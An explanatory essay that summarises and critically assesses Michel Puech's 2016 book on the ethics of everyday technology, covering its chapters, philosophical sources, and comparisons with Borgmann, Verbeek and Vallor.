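# Michel Puech's "The Ethics of Ordinary Technology" (2016): its argument and reception

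## The book, its author and the debate it entered

*The Ethics of Ordinary Technology* (2016) is a book by Michel Puech, a French philosopher at Paris-Sorbonne University, about the moral significance of everyday devices and habits. Puech argues that the ethics of technology should begin with ordinary technology, such as the phones, fridges, cars and email that people use daily without much thought. He sees the main agents of this ethics as individual users, who can learn to look after their own conduct and attention and so gain power over themselves, as distinct from power over nature or other people.

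Routledge published Puech's 230-page hardback on 27 April 2016, in the series Routledge Studies in Science, Technology and Society, and the paperback in January 2018. Routledge prints two endorsements, one by the American philosopher Albert Borgmann, on whose work Puech draws heavily, and one by Diane Michelfelder of Macalester College. Michelfelder praises the book's attention to small acts such as texting, driving and making coffee. She adds that this attention does not prevent people from resisting technology when they should, which critics of Puech's earlier work had doubted.

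### Applied ethics and the philosophy of technology

Philosophers commonly divide ethics into levels: metaethics, the study of how ethics is possible at all; normative ethics, the search for general duties, rules and values; and applied ethics, the study of what those general principles require in a particular field, such as medicine, business, engineering or war. Bioethics is a large and fairly coherent branch of applied ethics. Puech would like technoethics, the study of moral questions raised by technology, to become a branch of similar standing, covering every kind of dealing with human-made objects. The philosopher Mario Bunge had already used the word in a 1977 article, "Towards a technoethics". But Puech doubts that anyone can derive useful guidance on everyday devices from general principles, so he looks for help in a second discipline.

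That discipline, the philosophy of technology, studies what technology is, how it differs from science and how it shapes human life. The American philosopher Carl Mitcham, whose 1994 survey Puech follows, divides it into an engineers' tradition and a humanities tradition. In the mid-twentieth century, the best-known writers in the humanities tradition, including Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Herbert Marcuse, treated Technology more or less as a single force and mostly as a threat. From around 1980, Borgmann, Don Ihde and later Peter-Paul Verbeek turned to particular things and what people do with them. Philosophers call much of this newer work the "empirical turn", an international movement in which Guchet (2017), a philosopher at the University of Technology of Compiègne, places his own research. Puech also focuses on particular things, but he cares more about how people should live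 with them than about how engineers make them.

### A field with no address in France

Puech chose an unusual subject for a French philosopher. In *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?*, Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude-Vincent (2018) describe the philosophy of technology as a discipline with almost no institutions in France. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States had university chairs, journals and learned societies for it, but France had no journal and, until shortly before they wrote, no chair. Gilbert Hottois and Daniel Cérézuelle founded a French society in the early 1990s, but by 2018 it had been more or less dormant for ten years.

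Loeve and colleagues think that French philosophers saw technology everywhere and so never made it a separate specialism. Henri Bergson, for example, wrote about it throughout his career, but treated it as continuous with life and closely tied to science, ethics and politics. Those who did concentrate on it founded no schools. Gilbert Simondon, who wrote a 1958 thesis on technical objects, spent his career in psychology departments, and for decades architects and designers knew his work better than philosophers did. Ellul was more famous in the United States than in France.

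Vocabulary added to the difficulty. German writers had *die Technik*, a noun for the industrial arts as a whole. French writers before the First World War spoke of the technique of painting or masonry, but hardly ever of *la technique* on its own. Loeve and colleagues point out that Bergson's *Creative Evolution* (1907) is full of tools, machines and instruments but never uses the noun alone. *Technologie* meant the systematic study of arts and crafts, in the tradition of Diderot and D'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*. French scholars were strongly attached to that project and revived it between the wars, partly as an alternative to the philosophy of technology that supporters of the Nazi regime promoted in Germany.

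Loeve and colleagues were introducing a volume meant to show that a French community now exists, so they had some reason to stress how little had existed before. Still, one recollection fits their account. In *Experimentation in Technological Wisdom*, Goeminne (2013) recalls meeting Puech at a 2008 workshop at Roskilde University in Denmark. Goeminne was new to the field but had already read the French masters, Bruno Latour, Simondon and Bernard Stiegler, and had never heard of Puech.

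### Puech's path to the book

Puech started out as a historian of philosophy. His 526-page *Kant et la causalité* (1990) studies how Kant's critical system took shape and maps the little-known century of German philosophy between Leibniz and Kant, including Christian Wolff's disciples and opponents, the Newtonians and the sceptics. The French review site Nonfiction.fr, in *Michel Puech*, describes him as a classically trained philosopher who gradually moved into the critical analysis of modernity, and of technology in particular. Sdvig press' bibliography *Michel Puech* lists an article on the notion of law in the theory of knowledge as late as 2005. On The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, Puech says that he also teaches in engineering and business schools and consults for firms.

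Puech's first large book on technology, *Homo Sapiens Technologicus*, came out in French in 2008. Its subtitle joins a philosophy of contemporary technology to a philosophy of contemporary wisdom, and Puech has written about the two subjects together ever since. English-language readers encountered the book mainly through a 2014 symposium in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*.

By then Puech had published *Ordinary Technoethics* (2013), a ten-page article in the *International Journal of Technoethics*. The word "ordinary" comes from a quarrel in mid-twentieth-century British philosophy. One camp wanted to build an ideal language on the model of science, while the other, championed by J. L. Austin, examined how people really talk. Puech wants a similar change in ethics, from ideal rules to the moral skills people already exercise when they use their devices. Two of the article's terms,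 micro-actions and ordinary wisdom, return in chapter titles of the 2016 book. A micro-action is a small everyday choice or habit that carries moral weight, such as taking the stairs or checking a phone at dinner.

Puech drew largely on work from outside France, and the only title in French in the article's reference list is his own 2008 book. He takes the close description of life among artifacts from Borgmann and Ihde. He uses American pragmatism to get past what he calls the "aporetic snobbery" of the ordinary-language philosophers, their habit of endlessly refining questions without reaching a usable conclusion. His starting question, what is really important to a person and what that person can do to care for it, comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Puech also relies on Francisco Varela, a neuroscientist who held that ethics is a skill and not a body of knowledge.

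Puech uses the Asian sources for a different purpose. He thinks that modern societies pursued knowledge and power in the belief that these would spare them the effort of becoming wise, and that Western philosophy alone no longer has concepts strong enough to repair the mistake. He takes the *junzi* from Confucian thought, presenting this figure as an ordinary person who practises ethics well, and finds a training in attention to small things in Buddhism and Zen. In the article, he cites recent English-language books and articles by Pak-Hang Wong, Peter Hershock and Sulak Sivaraksa for these ideas, and no classical texts. He borrows a few usable ideas there without interpreting the traditions they come from.

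### The six chapters

The outline of chapter 1 below is based on the chapter's opening pages. The outlines of chapters 2 to 6 are based on the publisher's description and on shorter pieces Puech wrote on the same themes before and after 2016. Those pieces are good evidence of what he thought, but weaker evidence of how he argues in each chapter.

Chapter 1, "An Introduction to Technoethics", supplies the basic concepts. Puech begins by observing that people experience modern life as thoroughly technological. He then distinguishes the technosphere, the surroundings formed by human-made things, many of them in the background, from the proximal technosphere, the closer layer where people meet the world and devices affect how they perceive, act and think of themselves. He also separates technology from science. The central value of science is truth because science represents the world, while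 the values of technology are those of action because technology acts on the world. For Puech, that makes them ethical values from the start.

Puech next discusses the historian Melvin Kranzberg's dictum that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. He gives the example of a knife, which its owner may use as a tool or as a weapon. Having one is therefore neither good nor bad, but it does change the situation. A woman who packs a knife for a picnic on a solitary hike cannot quite rule out using it to frighten off an attacker. To judge her fairly, one has to consider both her intentions and what the knife makes possible. This is hard to deny. But Puech also makes the stronger claim that technology "always imports and sometimes imposes a values system". The knife example does not prove this, because it shows only that an object can give its owner new options.

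Puech sorts earlier work on the values in technology by the level at which it operates. Political critics such as Ellul, Marcuse, Langdon Winner and Andrew Feenberg ask whose power a technology serves, though Puech says the crude version of this approach tends towards conspiracy theory. Engineering ethics and other branches of applied ethics offer models for assessing values case by case. Puech wants to develop those models into what he calls existential awareness, which means examining how intimate, constant contact with artifacts affects the self. He considers this existential level more important than the moral non-neutrality in Kranzberg's dictum, and he names Borgmann as its pioneer and Michel Foucault as an indispensable guide.

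The title of chapter 2 is "Technosapiens: The Coevolution of Nature, Humankind, and Technology". Puech had already given a short account of such a coevolution in *Sustainability Means Ethics and This Is a Cultural Revolution*, a paper written after the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009. He writes there that species change slowly under the pressure to survive. Human beings brought culture, with language and technology as its two great accelerators. Cultural change now dominates natural change only because it is much faster, not because it is of a higher kind. Ecological trouble follows when cultural change outruns natural change. On this account, climate change is dangerous because of its speed, which makes the resulting instability unpredictable. Puech adds that nobody needed computer models to see the general problem, since the American writer George Perkins Marsh described humanity in 1864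 as burning the floors and doors of its own house for fuel.

Chapter 3, "Ordinary Technologies and Ethical Significance", applies the argument to everyday objects. The publisher's description mentions the fluid feel of a smartphone interface, the efficiency of a Dyson vacuum cleaner and the familiar noise of an antique one. Puech argues that the feelings attached to such things have moral significance and can even supply "ethical resources for the self". His 2013 article treats the choice between a smartphone and a phone that only calls and texts as an ethical one, because it affects whether a person will be permanently online, reachable, informed and spammed. Most people do not notice that they are making an ethical choice. Puech thinks noticing is most of what is needed, since a consistent person who sees that a habit matters will already have a reason to change it.

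In chapter 4, "The Self in the Age of Pervasive Technology", Puech turns from devices to their user. He prepares for this in the opening chapter by claiming that recent philosophers of technology are converging on the idea of a "technologically mediated self", one that experiences the world through its tools. His 2013 article applies the idea to practice. In discussing Facebook, he treats privacy briefly and concentrates on time, recalling the Roman Stoic Seneca's advice to reclaim one's own hours. The ancient schools of philosophy understood self-care as deliberate work of this sort on one's habits, time and attention.

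In Chapter 5, "Deep Sustainability and Personal Microactions", Puech uses "sustainable" in an unusual sense. In 2013 he defined it as the capacity to be accountable for one's personal and collective actions, and expressly rejected the idea that it means keeping up present levels of welfare and power. "Deep" recalls the deep ecology of the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. Puech accepts the term if depth means self-reform, of the kind that Henry David Thoreau practised at Walden Pond and that Gandhi made the basis of a national movement. He thinks personal change comes first and new institutions grow out of it. For the second step he appeals to Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied communities that manage shared resources without relying on the state or the market. Her cases support him less than he suggests, because they show that local groups can keep up durable rules and monitor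 one another, but not whether the members had to reform themselves first.

The last chapter, *Ordinary Wisdom in the Technosphere* (2016), runs to 65 pages by the publisher's count, more than a quarter of the book. Ordinary wisdom is practical wisdom that anyone can train in daily life, and Puech contrasts it with the heroic wisdom of the exceptional sage. His models in 2013 were the *junzi* and Seneca's *proficiens*, the person who is still making progress. *A Non-confrontational Art of Living in the Technosphere and Infosphere* (Puech, 2015) extended the idea to the infosphere, the surroundings formed by digital information. It drew on Asian philosophy, particularly Buddhism, and centred on non-confrontation, which Puech thought could decisively change how scholars in the humanities assess technology. In *Wisdom in the technosphere*, his 2018 chapter for a volume edited by Loeve and colleagues,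 he looks for methods in virtue ethics, the study of good character, and care ethics, which starts from attention to the needs of others. He calls the technosphere a "morally disruptive environment" and treats living well in it as a test of wisdom.

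## Why Puech starts from everyday devices

Puech starts with people who are already using their devices and asks what they know how to do well. Many other ethicists of technology start with a principle, such as privacy or fairness, and ask what it requires of engineers, firms or users. Puech explains his reasons in the 2013 article, where he moves from a complaint about professional ethics to a claim about how people learn to act well.

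### Why charters change so little

Puech objects to the word "applied" in "applied ethics". He says it refers to derivation, though a newcomer would take it to mean "applied to reality". A specialist takes ready-made principles from normative ethics, combines them with a list of the things that matter in some field, and derives rules for medicine, business or parenting. Nobody has the job of finding out whether people then behave differently. Puech calls this ideal applied ethics, and jokingly asks whether applying it would take an "applied applied ethics".

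Ethics committees turn such rules into charters and recommendations. According to Puech, staff read the advice, or pretend to, pin the charter to the wall and sigh. Occasionally somebody loses a job, or a lawsuit depends on a document that employees had to accept with a mouse click. Otherwise he sees no effect in practice. He relies on his own experience in universities and corporate consulting, and cites no survey or comparison of firms with and without a charter. His exceptions also matter more than he allows, because a document that can get people fired does affect their conduct, even if it only makes them cautious.

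In *Ethics of technology in France*, Goffi finds that French philosophers of technology have generally dismissed the methods of applied ethics, and that the best known of them had the gravest reservations about technology itself. Puech also distrusts applied ethics, but he does not share their reservations about technology.

To explain why charters fail, Puech turns to Francisco Varela, who held that ethical action happens in "immediate coping with what is confronting us" and does not start from a judgement. Someone who sees a stranger stumble, for example, puts out a hand before thinking about it. People pick up this competence as they grow up among others, and eventually stop noticing that they have it. Puech adds that people now grow up among microwave ovens, telephones and cars, so part of their moral competence is competence with these things. In the moment, they act from this skill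 rather than from the conclusions drawn from principles that a charter contains.

Gallagher (2024), in *An Adventure in Ethics*, traces Varela's idea to the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who described how novices become experts. Beginners follow instructions, depend on them less with practice, and eventually see what a situation calls for. Gallagher, who knew Varela, objects that skill alone may be only cleverness, which a criminal can also have. Aristotle's practical wisdom also includes knowing what is good. Varela drew on Buddhism for that knowledge, identifying the good with compassion and the relief of suffering. He also conceded that every society needs rules, but left it unclear how people should set them. Gallagher thinks setting them takes deliberation, often with others.

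Besides Frankfurt's question about what is really important, Puech offers two values of his own, satiety (the ability to have enough) and frugality (caring about satiety). He recommends these general values to everyone, so his ethics relies more on principles than his attack on the charters suggests.

### Learning morals like a mother tongue

Puech compares academic ethics to a dead language, used only in the classroom. Children learn their mother tongue through trial and error, living among people who speak it and show them goodwill. Most never become poets or orators, and none applies an ideal grammar. The education writer Marc Prensky called the generation that grew up with computers "digital natives", and Puech asks whether there could also be "ethical natives".

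This comparison also links Puech to ordinary-language philosophy. Austin examined the excuses people actually make and found fine distinctions in them, such as the one between doing something by mistake and doing it by accident. Puech expects a close look at people's habits with phones and fridges to reveal values in the same way.

The comparison with native speakers is limited, because common practice cannot settle what is right in the way that common usage more or less settles what is correct in a language. Puech would agree, since he thinks that affluent societies are eating and burning up the planet without noticing. Ordinary practice can only be the starting point for moral training. Puech half accepts this when he asks for "patient training and critical self-awareness" and recalls the Stoics' *askesis*, a daily moral exercise.

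Puech's preference for practice also explains why he derives ethics from the Greek *ethos*, with a short e, meaning custom or habit, rather than *êthos*, with a long one, meaning character. He reasons that character is only a disposition, which a person might never act on, whereas habits are facts. For him, values are "practices embedded in use". He compares this sense of *ethos* with "ethology", the study of animal behaviour, though that word comes from *êthos*. The contrast between habit and character is less sharp than it looks, since Aristotle thought that people form their characters through habit. Puech himself did not hold to it strictly, and by 2020 he was listing humility and courage among the virtues that technology requires.

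Puech draws on the social critic Ivan Illich to explain what these habits consist of. In ancient Rome, "vernacular" meant whatever people made at home or drew from the commons and could defend as their own, though they neither bought nor sold it. Illich revived the word to describe things like the mother tongue and domestic work. Puech extends it to people's skills with ordinary devices, which they also learn from one another, without professional experts.

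Illich's views only partly fit Puech's argument here. In 1982 Illich wrote that electronic devices force people to communicate "on the terms of the machines". Diane Michelfelder quotes the remark in Wiltse's *Relating to Things* (2020), a collection of essays that Puech first proposed and for a time co-edited. She replies that rewording a question for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is no more machine-like than pulling harder on a swollen door or rephrasing a question for a child. This is a fair answer about wording, but Illich also placed the vernacular outside the market, and companies own most of the services through which people now use these skills. Puech makes the same complaint about Facebook.

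### An email and some smaller acts

Puech's best example is writing an email. He lists the choices involved, and an imagined case shows what can depend on them. Suppose a manager has to tell a colleague that her project has lost its funding. The manager first chooses a medium. An email would let the colleague take in the news alone, a phone call would let her ask questions, and a text message would seem offhand. Sending the message late on Friday night is convenient for the manager but ruins the colleague's weekend. A message to her private address would reach her at home. Two lines may seem cold, but two pages may ease the manager's conscience more than they help the colleague. She will gather from the signature whether the manager is writing as a friend or as a superior.

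People make such judgements all the time, and Puech says that, as far as he knows, none of this comes from school, moral lectures or "pious readings". The example shows that people exercise moral skill without consulting a theory, but they may still rely on principles. If asked why the email should wait until Monday, the manager would probably say that people are entitled to their weekends.

Puech thinks that keeping earphones in while someone is talking used to be offensive but is now only slightly inattentive. The listener can take them out quickly, and the speaker can practise not minding. He also contrasts a pay-as-you-go phone account with an unlimited subscription that includes a free new handset every year. He holds subscribers responsible only for the small values they put into practice, not for everything corporations do, but he says that their choices "supply the energy for Leviathans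 and Moguls". He thinks a list of what a person eats in a day is an excellent test of their everyday ethics, because it reflects how they care for themselves and how they affect the economy and the environment.

The idea of ethics as skill fits some of these cases much better than others, because people need feedback to improve a skill. A person who keeps their earphones in while someone is talking to them can see the speaker's annoyance and do better next time. But eating a steak or using a phone gives people no such feedback about the emissions or mining involved in producing it, so they could go on eating and upgrading for decades without getting better at making ethical choices. They need information that practice does not give them, such as a label or a measured comparison, and often a principle about how much distant harm should count.

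### Other places to begin

Martin Heidegger gives a reason not to start from everyday life. People absorbed in errands and messages mostly do and want what everyone else does and wants, and nothing in the routine prompts them to ask whether the life they are leading is their own. They face that question only when they step back, above all when they face their own death. On this view, a philosopher who studies phone habits is studying what distracts people from the question. In his 2020 chapter for Wiltse's volume, Puech calls Heidegger's analysis of the ordinary brilliant and, like Heidegger, observes that things go unnoticed while they work smoothly, but he denies that people must leave everyday life behind to live authentically. Their positions are closer than Puech suggests, since Heidegger describes authentic existence as a changed way of taking up everyday life. They still disagree about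 whether ordinary things deserve a philosopher's attention for their own sake.

Albert Borgmann thinks that some everyday activities deserve a central place in life, and he has a test for telling which. Cooking a shared meal is a focal practice, his term for an activity that gathers people, things and values around it. It takes skill and brings people together, while a microwave dinner provides calories but requires neither. Puech adopts the example of the meal and shares Borgmann's confidence in everyday life. But in 2013 he refused to confine moral skill to "nostalgic" settings such as chopping wood or making marmalade, and he included emails and fridges too. His ethics therefore fits the way most people live, but it lacks Borgmann's test for which things deserve a central place. Frugality cannot fully replace that test, because it concerns how much to have rather than what to care about.

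The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek starts from how things shape what people do. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, Selinger retells one of Verbeek's favourite cases, a velour-covered couch with a stitched pattern that gradually appears as the fabric wears. This gives owners a reason to grow fond of the couch instead of replacing it. Verbeek's central example is obstetric ultrasound. Once a scan can reveal a serious disease, expectant parents have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, although nobody developed ultrasound to give them that decision.

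Verbeek concludes that moral agency belongs to people and things together. In the symposium that Selinger introduces, Martin Peterson objects that the Matterhorn also opens up new experiences for climbers, yet nobody credits a mountain with morally relevant intentions. Ibo van de Poel points out that laws and social structures shape conduct and can be judged morally, even though they aren't agents, and he suggests thinking of technologies similarly. Verbeek replies that he never took things to be moral agents on their own, and that people who see how things influence them can take more responsibility.

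Puech needs only the part that van de Poel accepts, that things influence how people act. He differs from Verbeek over who should respond. Verbeek wants designers to anticipate these influences, while Puech expects change to come from users. He writes that moral agency mostly seems built into artifacts because people have not cared enough. That may be true of couches, since an attentive owner can keep any couch for decades, but not of ultrasound, because parents still have to make their decision however attentive they are. The two approaches can be combined, as in Dorrestijn's *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* (2015), which applies Foucault's art of living to the ways technology shapes human existence.

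Defenders of principle-based applied ethics have a good answer to the story of the charter on the wall, which is that principles often change conduct without users having to read them. Suppose a firm decides that its staff are entitled to free evenings and sets its mail server to hold late messages by default until the next working day. An email sent on Friday night then arrives on Monday, however tactless the manager is. An explicit rule also gives a junior employee something to point to when a superior lacks the skill. So the failure of charters shows only that reading a principle seldom makes people better at living by it.

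Puech could reply that someone still has to know what to put in the rule, and that everyday practice is a better guide to this than theory. A chapter by D. E. Wittkower in Wiltse's volume supports him. Wittkower observes that consent between friends covers a particular occasion, so someone who once lent a truck to move a sofa has not lent it for good. But on a website, ticking one box can count as consent indefinitely. He concludes that users may reasonably expect to be able to revise their consent, and that companies' data policies should match what users expect. Wittkower starts from everyday manners, as Puech recommends, and arrives at a requirement for companies. Puech's contrast between working upwards from habits and downwards from principles hardly allows for this step, and Swierstra (2015), in *Does an Old Art Suffice for New Problems?*, likewise asks how Puech's later art of living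 relates to technology assessment.

### Attachment to things

In his 2020 chapter for Wiltse, Puech adds that people love some everyday things, which is another reason to begin with them. He mentions someone who wants a new phone out of infatuation, although last year's still works perfectly. Cicero thought it absurd to love inanimate things, because they cannot love anyone back. Puech answers that love does not have to be returned, and that things can love people back "in their own way".

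He explains this second claim using attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies the bond between a child and a caregiver. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes one of the theory's founding experiments, in which Harlow gave infant monkeys artificial mothers. The infants clung to one made of wood, sponge rubber and terry cloth, even when a wire figure supplied the milk. Psychologists cite this as evidence about children and parents, but Puech points out that the monkeys were bonding with an object. He infers that there was never a good reason to restrict the theory to bonds between people.

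He then takes four features of a caregiver and finds each of them in ordinary things:

- Children turn to a caregiver to calm down when they are frightened or distressed. Adults turn to their homes when they are ill, to Google Maps when they are lost and to the telephone after an accident.
- A caregiver gives protection and comfort. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott described how a blanket can console a small child, and Puech adds an adult's favourite garment, or the local radio station from home that a traveller falls asleep to.
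- Children draw security from having the caregiver close. Many adults keep a smartphone in a pocket or beside the bed.
- This security gives children the confidence to explore. With a phone, a traveller can explore an unfamiliar area, and people who are attached to their running shoes are readier to go out and run.

Puech also borrows the theory's account of attachment disorders. He links compulsive message-checking to a fear of loss, and addiction to video games to a search for reassurance that the game cannot give. This is a promising way to describe habits that people find hard to explain. But he is wrong to include technophobia and resistance to technological change among the symptoms. People can have good reasons for refusing a device, and diagnosing them does not address those reasons.

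Puech says little about AI in the chapter. He asks how far people should trust the algorithms that guide their lives, and warns that programs which learn a user's preferences can then modify or sell those preferences. He considers the emotional bond with such commercial products manipulative by design, but thinks people can knowingly love an app designed to seduce them, much as they might love a cake. He also worries that warnings about one-sided bonds with robots, which focus on the danger to humans, may make it harder to think about future AI "partners in life". He was writing about assistants such as Alexa, and Wittkower notes in the same volume that most of them could not tell one user from another. Puech does not say what an AI would have to be like for people to owe it anything.

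Puech comes close to giving phones and couches moral standing, which would mean that an owner could wrong them. He writes that failing to care for objects that care for us is a moral issue, and he recalls the Japanese tale of the *tsukumogami*, tools that turn into spirits after a hundred years of neglect. He presents this as the next step after ethicists extended moral concern beyond their own race and gender, and then to animals and ecosystems. But the case for animals rests on a fact about the animals, such as their capacity to suffer, while the argument for objects rests on their owner's attachment to them.

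Taking the cloth figure away from one of Harlow's infant monkeys would have wronged the monkey, which needed it. Nothing suggests that the cloth needed anything. The cloth was also a poor caregiver, since monkeys raised with only such figures later had great trouble living with other monkeys. It could comfort an infant but not respond to it, and Puech himself counts responsiveness among a caregiver's virtues.

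In her chapter in Wiltse's volume, Michelfelder gives a safer reason to treat things well. She suggests that people who are patient with Alexa may become more caring towards others, though she warns that Amazon and other companies have an interest in users' personal information. Any moral benefit would then go to the owners and the people around them. That is enough to support Puech's practical advice to notice bonds with devices and then decide whether to keep them, an attitude he calls detached attachment.

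## The individual user as the main moral agent

Deciding whether to keep a bond with a device takes some self-control. Puech thinks modern societies have neglected this self-control, and he makes recovering it the user's main moral task.

### Three kinds of power

In the book, Puech distinguishes power over the outer world (technology), power over other people (politics and domination), and power over oneself (ethics and wisdom). In its summary, the publisher calls technology "our first-intention method", meaning what people try first, and politics "our enduring obsession".

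Puech returns to the distinction in his chapter for Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent's *French Philosophy of Technology* (2018), where he applies it to smoking. Nicotine patches and electronic cigarettes are technological solutions. Governments exercise power over other people when they tax tobacco, ban smoking in some places and put deterrent images on packets. Smokers exercise power over themselves when they quit by changing their own habits and surroundings. Puech complains that people hardly mention this option because they assume that power over oneself is almost extinct.

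These powers are harder to separate than Puech suggests. A smoker who puts on a patch uses technology to gain power over herself, and trials have repeatedly found that patches help people quit. She may also welcome a smoking ban at work because it removes a temptation. Puech allows for this when he says that quitting involves building the right external environment as well as the right internal one. But then power over oneself often means using technology and law well, and the popularity of patches doesn't show that people have given up on that power.

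Puech explains the neglect in several ways. Aristotle thought people needed practical wisdom because circumstances are complicated and no rule covers them all. A simple interface seems to remove the complications, so its users see less need for judgement. Puech also borrows an idea from Peter Hershock, an American scholar of Buddhism, who describes a circle of control in which the better people get at controlling their circumstances, the more their circumstances require control. For example, someone who installs an app to limit interruptions then has to manage that app too.

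Puech places part of the blame on twentieth-century philosophy for what he calls the "eclipse of the self". In a chapter for Aagaard, Friis and colleagues' *Postphenomenological Methodologies* (2018), he refers to chapter 4 of his book for this idea. If the self is only the result of social forces, a philosopher who assesses a phone can ask what society is doing to its owner, but not whether the owner could use it to become a better person. Puech finds an alternative in Foucault's last lectures. After spending much of his career on how institutions shape people, Foucault turned to the exercises Greeks and Romans used to shape themselves. Some of these exercises needed equipment, such as a pen and a notebook for a private journal.

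Puech also describes the obsession with technology and domination as a "tragic western mental restriction". This is his weakest explanation, because he relies on Seneca, Thoreau and Foucault for his account of power over oneself, and all three were Western. People also still want such power. Puech himself notes the boom in self-tracking devices, whose owners want technology to help them change their own habits.

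### What self-care asks of a user

Puech's 2013 article contains most of the steps of a procedure for self-care, though he doesn't present it as one. Users start by noticing that they are making a choice. Puech asks whether people who overheat their flats or leave appliances on standby see their energy use as the result of decisions they could have made differently. He calls the sight of able-bodied people crowding an escalator beside an empty staircase "a (negative) image of the revolution to come". For him, perceiving that something matters ethically is "the clincher". This is plausible for appliances on standby, which many owners have never thought about, but much less so for cigarettes, since smokers see a warning on every packet and carry on. Compulsive message-checking is more like smoking, and people who want to stop usually need more than awareness.

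Next, users ask what is important, which may not be what is urgent or fashionable. This is Frankfurt's question, and it depends on people having attitudes towards their own desires. A man may want to check his messages at dinner and also wish he didn't want to. If he cares about the conversation, he sides against the desire to check them. Puech likewise treats care as a second-order attitude that guides a person's other attitudes and actions, and he wants people to act in line with the values they endorse. But someone could care wholeheartedly about owning the latest phone and live consistently with that. Frankfurt could accept this, because he separated what to care about from how to behave morally. Puech treats these as one question, so he needs other values to rule out such a life.

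Puech takes from Seneca's first letter to Lucilius the lesson that people should reclaim their time. Seneca admits that he wastes time too, but says he can at least tell how much and why. A phone's record of screen time makes the same kind of accounting easy today. For television and video games, Puech suggests counting the murders, gunshots and rapes a person consumes in a day. He uses the count to assess both wasted time and mental hygiene. He also suggests that people who never notice what they are consuming become less sensitive to violence, though he denies that such content determines what they do and cites no studies of its effects.

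Puech presents satiety and frugality as responses to abundance. In his chapter for Loeve and colleagues, he estimates that 80% of people in industrialised countries have adequate food and shelter and basic access to medicine and education. He considers this a new moral situation, since earlier moralists mostly wrote for people who had too little. He quotes Duane Elgin, a writer on voluntary simplicity, who distinguishes poverty, which is involuntary and debilitating, from simplicity, which people choose and which gives them more freedom. By Puech's estimate, his advice to want less does not suit a fifth of people even in industrialised countries.

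The American philosopher Michael Slote illustrates satiety with a person who turns down a second cup of tea they would have enjoyed, simply because they are satisfied with one. Puech proposes studying a "satisficing" use of Amazon in the same spirit. For example, a shopper would stop looking once they found a kettle that was good enough, rather than compare forty.

### Where ordinary wisdom comes from

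Puech models moral progress on Stoic training. The early Stoics drew a hard line between the sage, who was very rare, and everybody else. They said that a person drowns just as surely an arm's length below the surface as at the bottom of the sea. Seneca took more interest in the *proficiens*, the person still making progress, whom Puech describes as "the progressor and not professor in wisdom". He thinks users can train in the same way while driving, cooking or sending messages, without first giving up technology. But the Stoics trained themselves to regard possessions as indifferent. Epictetus advised anyone fond of a jug to remember that it was only a jug, so that they would not be upset when it broke. Puech wants people to depend less on their possessions and also to take better care of them.

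The Confucian *junzi* supports Puech's claim that wisdom is open to everyone. The word originally meant the son of a lord, but Confucius used it for a person of good character, whatever their birth. Puech goes further and calls the *junzi* an "ordinary performer of ethics". In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, the *junzi* is such a demanding ideal that Confucius says he has not lived up to it himself. His students also trained through rituals and their roles as children, parents and officials, so other people corrected them much more than they would correct someone alone with a screen.

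*Gewu*, literally "reaching things", is a practice from later Confucianism. Puech explains it in his 2020 chapter for Wiltse as giving full attention to the coherence of the things one encounters. He thinks people can apply this awareness to anything at any time. The Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming tried *gewu* on some bamboo as a young man. After seven days he had learned nothing and made himself ill, and he later concluded that people should look for moral principles in their own minds. Someone who pays this kind of attention to a phone may likewise learn more about their own habits than about the phone.

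Puech discusses *samu*, the Japanese name for meditation during chores, on pages 165–167 of his 2016 book. The practice has a partly economic origin. *Do Dishes, Rake Leaves*, in the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar, explains that the Chan school in China, from which Japanese Zen descends, gave up wandering and begging for alms in favour of communal living. The monks then had to clean, cook and garden, and this work became part of their training. Musō Soseki, a fourteenth-century Zen master, taught that there is no disparity between meditation and activity.

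Puech extends *samu* to driving and even to shopping in a mall, saying that nothing is too futile to serve as a meditative exercise "in the right circumstances". Those circumstances are hard to find in a mall, where retailers compete for the attention that *samu* requires, whereas a monastery is organised to protect it. A shopper could also give full attention to every shirt on the rack without wondering who sewed it. *Samu* trains concentration, but Puech has to rely on his account of the virtues to explain how people should use it.

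### Puech's virtues and Vallor's

In the 2020 chapter, Puech lists the virtues from his book as awareness, autonomy, harmony, humility, benevolence and courage. He lists them alongside the twelve that the American philosopher Shannon Vallor recommends in *Technology and the Virtues*, also published in 2016: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and wisdom. Like Puech, Vallor combines Greek, Confucian and Buddhist ideas about training one's character.

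Only humility and courage appear by name on both Puech's and Vallor's lists, but other virtues overlap. Puech's benevolence is close to Vallor's empathy and care, and his autonomy requires something like her self-control. Awareness is the virtue most particular to Puech, because he thinks people go wrong mainly by not noticing what they are doing.

The important difference is that Vallor includes justice and civility. By civility she means a readiness to deliberate with fellow citizens about policy and to work with them for shared goods, which is much more than politeness. In her account, good character therefore includes taking part in the institutions that govern technology, which none of Puech's six virtues requires. Vallor's virtues would give a parent a reason to attend a meeting about the school's phone policy, while Puech's would mainly give them a reason to put their own phone away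 at dinner.

Puech follows Foucault in locating justice in the conduct of individuals, and asks how a person acts justly or unjustly before asking how a city should be governed. He also doubts that institutions can cope with the largest problems. On climate change, he cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who calls it a "perfect moral storm", and infers that an ethical turn can take place only at the individual level. Gardiner, however, called in 2014 for a global constitutional convention to protect future generations, which would mean building a new institution where the existing ones had failed.

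### From private habits to public effects

Puech's definition of "sustainable" makes people accountable for collective actions as well as personal ones, so he has to explain how small private choices add up to something public. His most encouraging evidence comes from user-led innovation. In the 2013 article he cites Eric von Hippel, an economist who studied how users, as well as manufacturers, develop new products. In 2018 he adds his own examples. Phone companies introduced text messaging as a minor technical channel, and users turned it into an everyday way of talking. Readers chose Wikipedia over expensive encyclopedias, and the French chose the open Internet over Minitel, their centralised national network. Puech also includes people who clean with white vinegar, who ignore the makers of cleaning products rather than fight them.

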